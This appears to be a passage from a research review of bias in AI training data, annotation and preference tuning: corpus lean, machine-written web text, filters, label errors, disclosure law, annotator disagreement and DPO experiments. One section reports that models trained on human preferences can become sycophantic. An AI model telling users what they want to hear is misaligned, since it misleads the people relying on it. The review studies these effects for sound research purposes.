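The ratios are less precise than their decimal places imply, because the classifier makes errors. On news articles that people had already labelled, it identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and Ceron and colleagues conclude that they may have undercounted left-leaning documents. But the classifier also labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left- or right-leaning. Well over 90% of the documents in these training sets are classed as neutral, so even a much lower error rate could mean that a fair share of the documents classed as political are actually neutral. The direction of the lean is better supported, because a separate count for three of the pretraining sets,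 which used ratings of news outlets instead of the classifier, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning articles.

There is also no agreed baseline for this ratio. A ratio of 1.77 could overrepresent or underrepresent the left compared with readers, voters or everyone who writes online. Ceron and colleagues do not argue that developers should aim for a ratio of 1.

### Machine-written text

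Programs that detect machine-written text miss some of it and wrongly flag some human writing, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. Suppose a detector flags 80% of machine-written pages and 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 23% of a crawl, the true share s satisfies

0.80 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s) = 0.23

which gives s = 0.24. Crawls from before the release of ChatGPT are useful for estimating the false alarms, because nearly every page the detector flags there must be a mistake.

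Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, using two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages with a reasonable amount of text contained passages that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 in the two years before.

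The text is unevenly spread. The share was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages without English. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .gov and .edu sites, and 11.6% on the most linked-to domains but 27.5% on the least linked-to.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted websites instead of pages and found that 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written prose, as did 13.6% of the sites that Bing's search results linked to in 2025. The paper treats both figures as lower bounds. Many of these sites share an owner, so they are not independent sources.

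Both studies describe the web before developers filter it, and the share of machine-written text in a training corpus may be quite different. Machine-written text can be accurate, but a page written by a model may also repeat that model's mistakes, and it would look like another source in a later model's training data.

### What the filters keep and remove

C4's developers deleted every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter and found that it had removed about 8% of the documents and 21% of the text. They grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

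The list removed an estimated 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These estimates come from a program that guesses dialect from word use. It was trained on tweets, so its labels for long web pages are rough, but its errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap this wide. Documents that mention sexual orientation were also especially likely to be removed. In a small sample, the researchers judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

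Other filters try to select good text. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random pages of Common Crawl, and used it to favour pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, built a replica of this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

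The replica gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. With the other factors held fixed, a school in an entirely rural county scored about 7 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county, and a doubling of local home values added 1 point. These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic had a stronger effect on opinion pieces, where an article about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food.

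Gururangan and colleagues then scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets they rate as unreliable. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. With so many articles, a large difference would have shown up, so the filter's "quality" scores seem to reflect mostly style and subject, and a well-edited hoax would probably pass.

This result concerns a filter from 2020, and developers have since tried many others, but changing the filter may not change a corpus's politics much. Ceron and colleagues compared the four pretraining sets on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, and found that the sets leaned the same way on all eight, though the strength of the lean differed on some.

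### Errors in the answer key

Alongside training data, researchers use test sets, which are labelled examples for measuring how good a model is. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used sets of images, text and audio. They trained a model on each set, used it to predict labels for examples it had not seen, and flagged those where it confidently predicted a different label from the one given. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example, or each one in a random sample for the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

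The workers confirmed about half of the flagged cases. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. ImageNet, a well-known image set, had 2,916 errors among 50,000 labels. The true rates are probably higher, since the workers checked only the examples that the model flagged.

Some of these "errors" may be honest disagreements. In a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 725 labels failed the check, but in 552 of those cases no answer won a majority of the workers.

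Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets that Northcutt and colleagues studied further. However, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, presumably because they had learned the labellers' habits. On ImageNet, a small model would overtake a larger one if the share of mislabelled examples rose by six percentage points.

Test material also ends up in training corpora. Dodge and colleagues found between 2% and 25% of the reference answers from several text-generation tests word for word in C4, so a model trained on C4 could score well by memorizing them.

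### Tracing an answer to its training text

OLMoTrace matches answers to the training data of OLMo models. Searching trillions of tokens for each phrase of an answer would take far too long, so the tool uses an index made in advance, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the answer, the tool looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in the index. The longest match must be one of the two neighbouring entries, so one lookup per starting word is enough. Liu and colleagues report an average of 4.5 seconds for answers of about 460 tokens.

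The paper warns against assuming that matching training text caused a model's output, and one of its examples shows why. While solving a competition problem, an OLMo model wrote out the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which is 210, and the tool found the same line in the training data. The model may have memorised the line or learned to do such sums from thousands of others, and it would write the same thing in either case.

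The lack of a match also proves little. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace and another method on computer code with some names changed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the other method on a 100-point measure of how high the true source ranked. Each changed name breaks the match into short pieces that occur in many documents.

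Influence functions come closer to the causal question. They estimate how the model's answer would change if one training example had counted slightly more. In outline, the score is

influence = ∇L(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(example)

Here L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with a small change in each of the model's parameters, and the Hessian H measures how the gradient of the total training loss changes with those parameters. A positive score means more weight on the example would make the answer more probable.

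For a model with billions of parameters, H has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The score also measures the effect of each training example separately. If a thousand pages give the same date, each may have almost no influence, because the model would have learned the date from the other 999.

### Documentation and disclosure

Developers could save auditors much of this work by documenting their data. Dodge and colleagues point to two proposals from 2018, datasheets and data statements. A datasheet answers standard questions about a dataset, such as why its makers built it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suitable for. A data statement describes the language varieties in a dataset and the people who wrote and labelled it. Both suit small datasets better than web crawls, whose authors are mostly unknown. For crawls, Dodge and colleagues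 recommend documenting the websites, the text itself and the text that the filters removed.

Someone else can also reconstruct the record later. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced the origins, licences and characteristics of 1,858 finetuning datasets. These were bundled into 44 larger collections, which is how developers usually encounter them.

Leading developers disclose much less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover the data, the model and its use. The average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell after 2024 partly because the indicators became stricter and newly added companies scored low, but companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from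 74%. Companies tended to score poorly on training data in all three editions. The index measures only disclosure, so a company with a badly skewed corpus could in principle score high.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, doesn't disclose what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Fully open models, including one from a Swiss public consortium, are exceptions.

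### What the law asks

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. A summary may name a dataset's source and say when it was collected, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). An illustrator could therefore learn that a company used a certain image collection without learning whether the collection contained a particular drawing.

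xAI is challenging California's AI disclosure law. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, and on November 18, 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit appeals court to reverse that decision. The court had not published a ruling by November 28. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, California argues that transparency to the public is an important governmental interest.

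Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training and test data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as December 2027.

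Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. In the Commission's template, providers list the main datasets and the domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10%. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Outsiders could use a list of domains to match sites to ratings, the third step of an audit, at least for the largest sources.

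US federal rules focus on a model's outputs. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting the principles into contracts. Vendors can use documents such as system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and evaluations to show compliance, so an agency can buy a model without learning what is in its training data.

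### From contents to behaviour

An inventory of a corpus doesn't show what a model learned from it, so Ceron and colleagues also asked the models about the eight policy issues and compared their answers with the stances in their training data. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. But each correlation rests on only eight issues, and for one model, Pythia, it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers do not treat the pattern as proof that the data caused the stances; proving that would require retraining the models on altered data.

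Outsiders cannot sample the training data of most commercial models. Findings about C4, FineWeb or Dolma 3 apply to those models only to the extent that their developers started from similar crawls and filtered them in similar ways.

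## Studies of the people who label data

A dataset alone doesn't show whether other annotators would have labeled it differently. To find out, researchers ask different people to rate the same items, record who those people are, and compare the ratings. Who the annotators are, the instructions they receive, their working conditions, and the shortcuts they take can all bias the labels.

### Measuring agreement

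The obvious measure of agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It is misleading when one label is very common, because two people who call nearly everything harmless will usually match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comments:

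| | B: offensive | B: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| A: not offensive | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 76 comments. Each calls 40% of the comments offensive, so if they had labelled at random at that rate, they would have agreed 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.50.

Similar raw agreement can give quite different kappas. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers whether a tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them personally. Pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on the first question (kappa 0.48) and 74% on the second (kappa 0.30). These figures imply chance agreement of about 54% on the first and 63% on the second, presumably because workers answered "no" more often to the personal question.

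Krippendorff's alpha is a more general measure, which compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing ratings, and it can weight disagreements by size. A common version squares the difference between two ratings, so on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 1 and 2. For the table above, alpha is also 0.50.

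Neither measure shows whether the labels are right. Two annotators who share a prejudice can have a kappa of 1, and the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates accuracy from agreement, would give them both high accuracy estimates.

Low agreement is just as ambiguous, because carelessness, a vague question and honest differences of opinion can all cause it. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed ratings of 2,338 YouTube comments on US cable news videos. Alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.18 for offensiveness among Democrats, 0.14 among Republicans and 0.21 among Independents, so raters disagreed a great deal even within their own political group. One comment predicted that the "Dems" would soon count abortions as covid deaths. All the Independents who rated it found it offensive, as did 78% of the Republicans and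 66% of the Democrats.

Removing "bad" annotators from a project can also remove a point of view. Pandita and colleagues tried a method that scores annotators largely by how well they agree with others. On a dataset of toxicity ratings, dropping the lowest scorers removed 12 Republicans, 3 Democrats and 2 Independents. The Republicans may have been careless, in which case dropping them improved the data, or they may have sincerely disagreed with the other annotators about what is toxic.

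### Who the annotators are

Sap and colleagues looked for dialect bias in two sets of tweets widely used to train hate-speech detectors, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. A program estimated from the wording how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller set and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. The correlation alone doesn't prove that annotators misjudged tweets in that dialect. The researchers who built the smaller set had searched for terms from a list of hate speech, which could have brought in different kinds of tweets in different dialects.

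In the later study *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 people in the US rated how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words but no slurs. The participants also answered questionnaires on seven attitudes, including racist beliefs, support for free speech and traditionalism.

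Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings better than their race did. On the prejudiced posts, the higher people scored for racist beliefs, the less racist they found the posts (a correlation of −0.57). The correlation with political conservatism was −0.44. Black participants rated these posts as slightly more offensive than White participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them, or in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

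Because fifteen posts is a small sample, the team also had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters again differed from the others, this time by rating posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. A project that balanced its annotators by race but not by politics or beliefs could have missed most of these differences.

Annotators can also leave personal habits in the data, especially if they write the examples themselves. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which crowd workers wrote questions or sentences for testing language understanding. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the examples. Telling a model who wrote each example raised its accuracy on that set from 52.2% to 56.4%, although the writer's identity should have no bearing on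 the answer.

The researchers then tested models on examples by authors whose work was missing from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size, for all five groups of unseen authors. To check whether harder questions could explain such drops, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of each of the most productive authors' examples into the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and in CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, so the earlier errors came from unfamiliarity with the author's style rather than from the difficulty of the material. The third dataset, which was far larger and had more authors, showed little of this effect. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples.

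### Crowds and experts on safety

Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the US each rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters from twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. They counted a conversation as unsafe for a rater who answered "yes" to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems.

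The team dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 gave 36,400 overall ratings, about a third of them "unsafe". Among ethnic groups, Latino raters agreed most with one another when the measure corrected for chance, but White raters did when the measure was the share choosing the most popular answer.

In-house safety experts had labelled the same conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of them. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Random error would not produce such a lopsided split. But the comparison cannot show whether the crowd was too lenient or the experts too strict. A majority vote also hides large minorities, since a conversation that 45 of 104 people consider unsafe still counts as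 safe.

### Preferences across countries and generations

Preference data raise the same problem and affect chatbots more directly. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose the topics, saw answers from up to four models and rated each answer with a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

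The ranking of models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the US, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Part of this could be due to topic, since a model may do well on the subjects one region prefers. However, Kirk and colleagues found cases where people from different backgrounds asked virtually the same question, such as whether God exists, and preferred different answers.

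The team then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. In one comparison, letting 100 White participants choose suited the population as a whole slightly better than letting a representative sample of 100 choose, but it suited non-White participants worse. No choice pleased most people. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the four on offer.

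PRISM's participants all spoke English, and the sample leaned White, Western and educated. The preferences of random samples of 100 people barely distinguished the top ten models, so results for small groups are uncertain.

HUMAINE is much larger but covers only two countries. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant sent the same messages to two unnamed models, for at least three turns, and then chose a winner or declared a tie. The researchers estimated the strength of 28 models with the formula

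P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here ν sets how common ties are, and η is model A's lead over model B for a particular participant. The lead is the difference in the models' general strength plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. This separates the influence of age from that of politics, even though every participant has both. But because the adjustments are added together, the formula can't represent a preference found only among, say, young Republicans.

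Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55; in the UK it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so some of these differences are noise, but noise should affect the rankings by ethnicity and politics about as much. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells this kind of recruitment.

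### What the instructions ask

Different instructions can change the labels even when the tweets and the type of worker stay the same. Sap and colleagues (2019) collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third received a prompt to consider the author's likely race.

| Tweets in African American English | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race prompt |
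|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone: "yes" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me: "yes" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Each group rated the same tweets, so how material was selected for the original datasets cannot explain the drop. The wording of the question mattered even more than the extra information. Without any prompt, workers were 16 percentage points more likely to say that a tweet could offend someone than that it offended them, and a dataset that only labels tweets "offensive" does not distinguish between these two judgments.

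The experiment doesn't show which answers are best. Mentioning race may have helped workers understand the tweets, or it may have made them reluctant to seem prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. Three quarters of the workers were White.

### Conditions of work

Tired, stressed or badly paid annotators may judge differently, but there is much less evidence about this than about the effects of annotators' identities. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to look for such differences. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

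They show with simple arithmetic why a large workforce wouldn't solve the problem. If raters make a fraction f of their judgments under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring the supportive answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an even split between two answers becomes 53 to 47. As with any bias, collecting more labels would not make the split even again.

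Raters who share working conditions also provide less independent information, as do AI judges on a panel who share errors. If 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and the correlation within each team is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Nobody has tested the framework on real rater data, and the numbers in these examples are illustrative. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from workers who moderate violent or abusive content, not from raters who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would measure the emotional tone of three versions of an open model. It could show whether their measures work, but not whether strained raters caused the tone. A direct test needs either records of what each rater saw and when, which AI companies rarely release, or an experiment that puts raters under different conditions.

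The effects of pay and time pressure on ratings are equally uncertain. PRISM and HUMAINE both paid £9 an hour, and DICES timed its raters to catch inattentive ones, but none of the three varied pay or deadlines to see whether the ratings changed.

### Length, confidence and agreement

Annotators can see an answer's length and tone at a glance, but checking its facts takes time. They may therefore reward features that merely tend to accompany good answers.

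Kirk and colleagues tried to prevent a preference for length by instructing every model to keep its answers to 50 words or fewer. Longer answers still scored higher, as did numbered lists and answers that ended with a question. Refusals lowered the score, and so did reminders that the model was an AI without opinions. But all these features together explained only 6% of the variation in scores. A longer answer may also contain more useful information, so the correlation doesn't prove a bias. Proving one would require comparing answers with the same content and different lengths.

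Petrova and colleagues cite a study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, which found that people giving feedback put too little weight on factual errors and that an assertive tone biases their judgments. They also cite work by Junlong Li and colleagues, which found that people favoured answers matching their own stance and were less sensitive to errors than advanced language models.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A model trained on such preferences can become sycophantic, meaning it tells users what they want to hear.

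HUMAINE's results fit the idea that people often choose for reasons other than reliability. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons when asked about trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when asked for the overall winner. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they picked an overall winner without seeing a difference in trustworthiness. The two models may have been equally trustworthy, or a short chat on a topic of the participant's choice may not have revealed the difference.

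### Annotators who hand the task to a chatbot

An annotator paid by the task can paste each item into a chatbot and submit its answer. The dataset then attributes the chatbot's label to, for instance, a 60-year-old woman in Ohio. If many annotators do this, apparent differences between groups will shrink, and the labels will carry the chatbot's biases.

The usual quality checks could make matters worse. Two people who use the same chatbot will mostly agree, which raises kappa and makes them look like the best annotators in the pool. Different chatbots also share many errors, as Kohli's panel of AI judges did, so annotators using different chatbots would still add little independent information. Checks for speed or repetitive answers, like those in DICES, would catch only the most careless copying. Kirk and colleagues discouraged participants from submitting machine-written survey answers,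 but participants could easily ignore the request.

### How little demographics explain

If annotators' backgrounds shape their labels, a demographically balanced pool is an obvious remedy to try. The main objection is that demographics poorly predict how a particular person will label a particular item. Inferring an individual's behaviour from a group average is called the ecological fallacy.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether annotators' demographics help predict their labels, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. They trained a model to predict each annotator's labels, then added a component for what people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation had in common. As a control, they assigned annotators to groups at random. The real groups were no more useful than the random ones. For women,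 for example, the model scored 62.3 out of 100 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

This model already had many labels from each annotator, so group membership may have added no further information. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger model on annotators whose labels it had never been given, across five tasks that included politeness and the DICES safety ratings. Age, gender, race and education still barely improved the predictions. For annotators whose labels the model had been given, identifying the individual helped far more than adding demographics.

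Some earlier findings of group differences may also have resulted from how the data were analysed. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed a set of offensiveness ratings in which a previous study had found demographic effects. Each annotator had given about 50 ratings. An analysis that ignores this treats 50 ratings from one strict woman as 50 separate pieces of evidence about women. After the reanalysis allowed for each person's general strictness, no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own. The same was true of a set of hate-speech ratings. Traits did matter in combination with content. For instance, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

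Not all the evidence points this way. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of demographic attributes help substantially to explain labels, even where single attributes do not. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that the tweets themselves account for 92% of the variation in a set of sexism labels, which leaves at most 8% for demographics. Yet in the same data, the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet as sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator.

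A trait can be nearly useless for predicting an individual annotator's answers and still change the final labels. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another find a comment offensive. Knowing an annotator's group lets us guess their answer correctly 55% of the time, barely better than chance. But a majority vote of 1,000 annotators from the first group will almost certainly be "offensive", and a vote of 1,000 from the second "not offensive". The small group difference remains because it shifts the votes in a consistent direction, while the much larger differences between individuals average out.

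The make-up of the annotator pool can affect the labels, but balancing it by demographics doesn't guarantee balanced labels. A pool with the right proportions of each race and age group can still lean towards one view of free speech, and people who sign up for online piecework may differ from others of their age and race. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset makers also measure and report the relevant attitudes. Their second study measured each attitude with a single question.

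### From different labels to different models

Rating studies compare people, so they can't show whether a difference between annotators carries over to a model trained on their labels. Training on labels from thousands of annotators may average out their differences, or it may exaggerate a small but consistent one.

There is some evidence of exaggeration. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the smaller set of tweets in their 2019 study. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46% of those in African American English but only 9% of those in White-aligned English. But they did not train a second classifier on other people's labels for the same tweets, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the annotators and how much from the choice of tweets. To separate the two, researchers have to train the same model on different groups' labels and compare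 the results, as Ali and colleagues did with 1,095 raters.

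## Training experiments: how bias passes from data and labels into models

Some training experiments change only the raters. Others keep the labels the same and change the underlying model or the text it learns from.

### Same answers, different raters

Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 raters in the US and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025). They had an open model without safety filters answer questions about gender from existing test sets. To vary the answers, they sometimes told the model to respond as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each rater scored five answers from a pool of 1,761 on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or about three per answer for each quality. Raters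 gave the same answer different ratings about 85% of the time.

Some of the disagreement correlated with participants' gender, politics and race. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for White ones. The differences in probability are smaller. An 18% drop in the odds lowers a 50% chance to 45%, and a 44% increase raises it to 59%.

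The team then tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on each group's ratings. In each comparison, both groups supplied the same number of ratings. The tuning method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns directly from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. It gives every answer a score

s(answer) = log P_new(answer) − log P_old(answer)

where P_old is the answer's probability before tuning and P_new its probability now. Training then reduces the loss

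−log σ(s(accepted) − s(rejected))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the accepted answer gains more probability than the rejected one. Since the ratings determine which answer counts as accepted, raters with different standards push the model in different directions.

An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, graded the tuned models' answers. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those tuned on men's. For emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those tuned on Black participants'. When models were tuned on ratings of one quality, the groups' models did not differ significantly on the other.

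The groups who gave higher ratings for emotional awareness ended up with lower-scoring models, perhaps because generous raters accept more mediocre answers, so training on their ratings improves a model less. The AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also have contributed if its grades match some groups' standards more closely than others'. Two human experts checked its grades on 50 answers and agreed with 85% of them, but this doesn't rule out such a bias. Because GPT-4o-mini graded every model, the experiment can't show whether Black participants, for example, would have preferred the model tuned on their own ratings.

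People within each group also often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model tuned on "women's ratings" therefore reflects an average of differing judgments. Only 138 participants were Black, which limited each side of the ethnic comparison to at most 690 ratings per quality. Every question concerned gender, a subject on which men and women may differ more than they do on tax advice, for example.

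### Combining the ratings

The rule for combining the ratings had a larger effect than the choice of raters. Ali and colleagues tuned the models on the full set of toxicity ratings under five rules and compared them with the untuned models:

| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
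| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information that voting discards. However, keeping every rating also leaves more training data, with about three ratings per answer, while the unanimous rule discards most of the answers, so its poor result may simply reflect a lack of data.

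Averaging gives a fairer comparison with majority voting because both leave one label per answer, so the number of labels can't explain why averaging did better. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating.

A more likely explanation is that majority voting works badly with three raters and a five-point scale. If three people rate an answer 1, 4 and 5, no rating has a majority, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The result is then just one rater's opinion, which would explain why these two rules performed about equally well. The average, 3.3, rounds to 3 and takes all three ratings into account. With a yes-or-no question or thirty raters per answer, majority voting might work much better.

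The team also tested coarser scales. The five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, a three-point version by 0.225 and a two-point version by 0.198. But all participants had used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged the categories afterwards, dropping neutral ratings from the two-point version. The test therefore measures the effect of discarding detail, and people who had only two options might have answered differently.

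The reduction in toxicity also depended on the training method. When the researchers tuned models for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation, in which a model writes several answers and shifts towards those that score above the group's average, reduced it by only 0.020.

On these figures, switching from majority voting to keeping every rating lowers toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the difference between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings. A developer could recruit a balanced pool of raters and still lose much of what they contributed in how it processes their answers.

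### What a reward model inherits

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, keeping the preference data the same and changing the model. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, called the base model, so the reward model's scores could partly reflect what the base model learned before any annotator was involved.

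To find out, the researchers used a method called exhaustive token search:

1. Give the reward model a prompt, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Try every token in its vocabulary as the answer and record each score.
3. Rank the tokens from best to worst.

Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. Earlier work using this method found two reward models, from the same developer and trained on the same preference data, that had different top-scoring answers to this question. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

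The new study tested ten leading open reward models on 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It used 263 words that experts had sorted into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family"). On prompts about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on prompts about the worst thing.

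Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion words over agency words, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 and 2.33.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the base models themselves, even in versions that had been through pretraining only. They also measured the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. In theory, tuning a model with a reward r, and with a penalty for moving too far from the starting point, produces the probabilities

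P₂(answer) = P₁(answer) × exp(r(answer)/β) / Z

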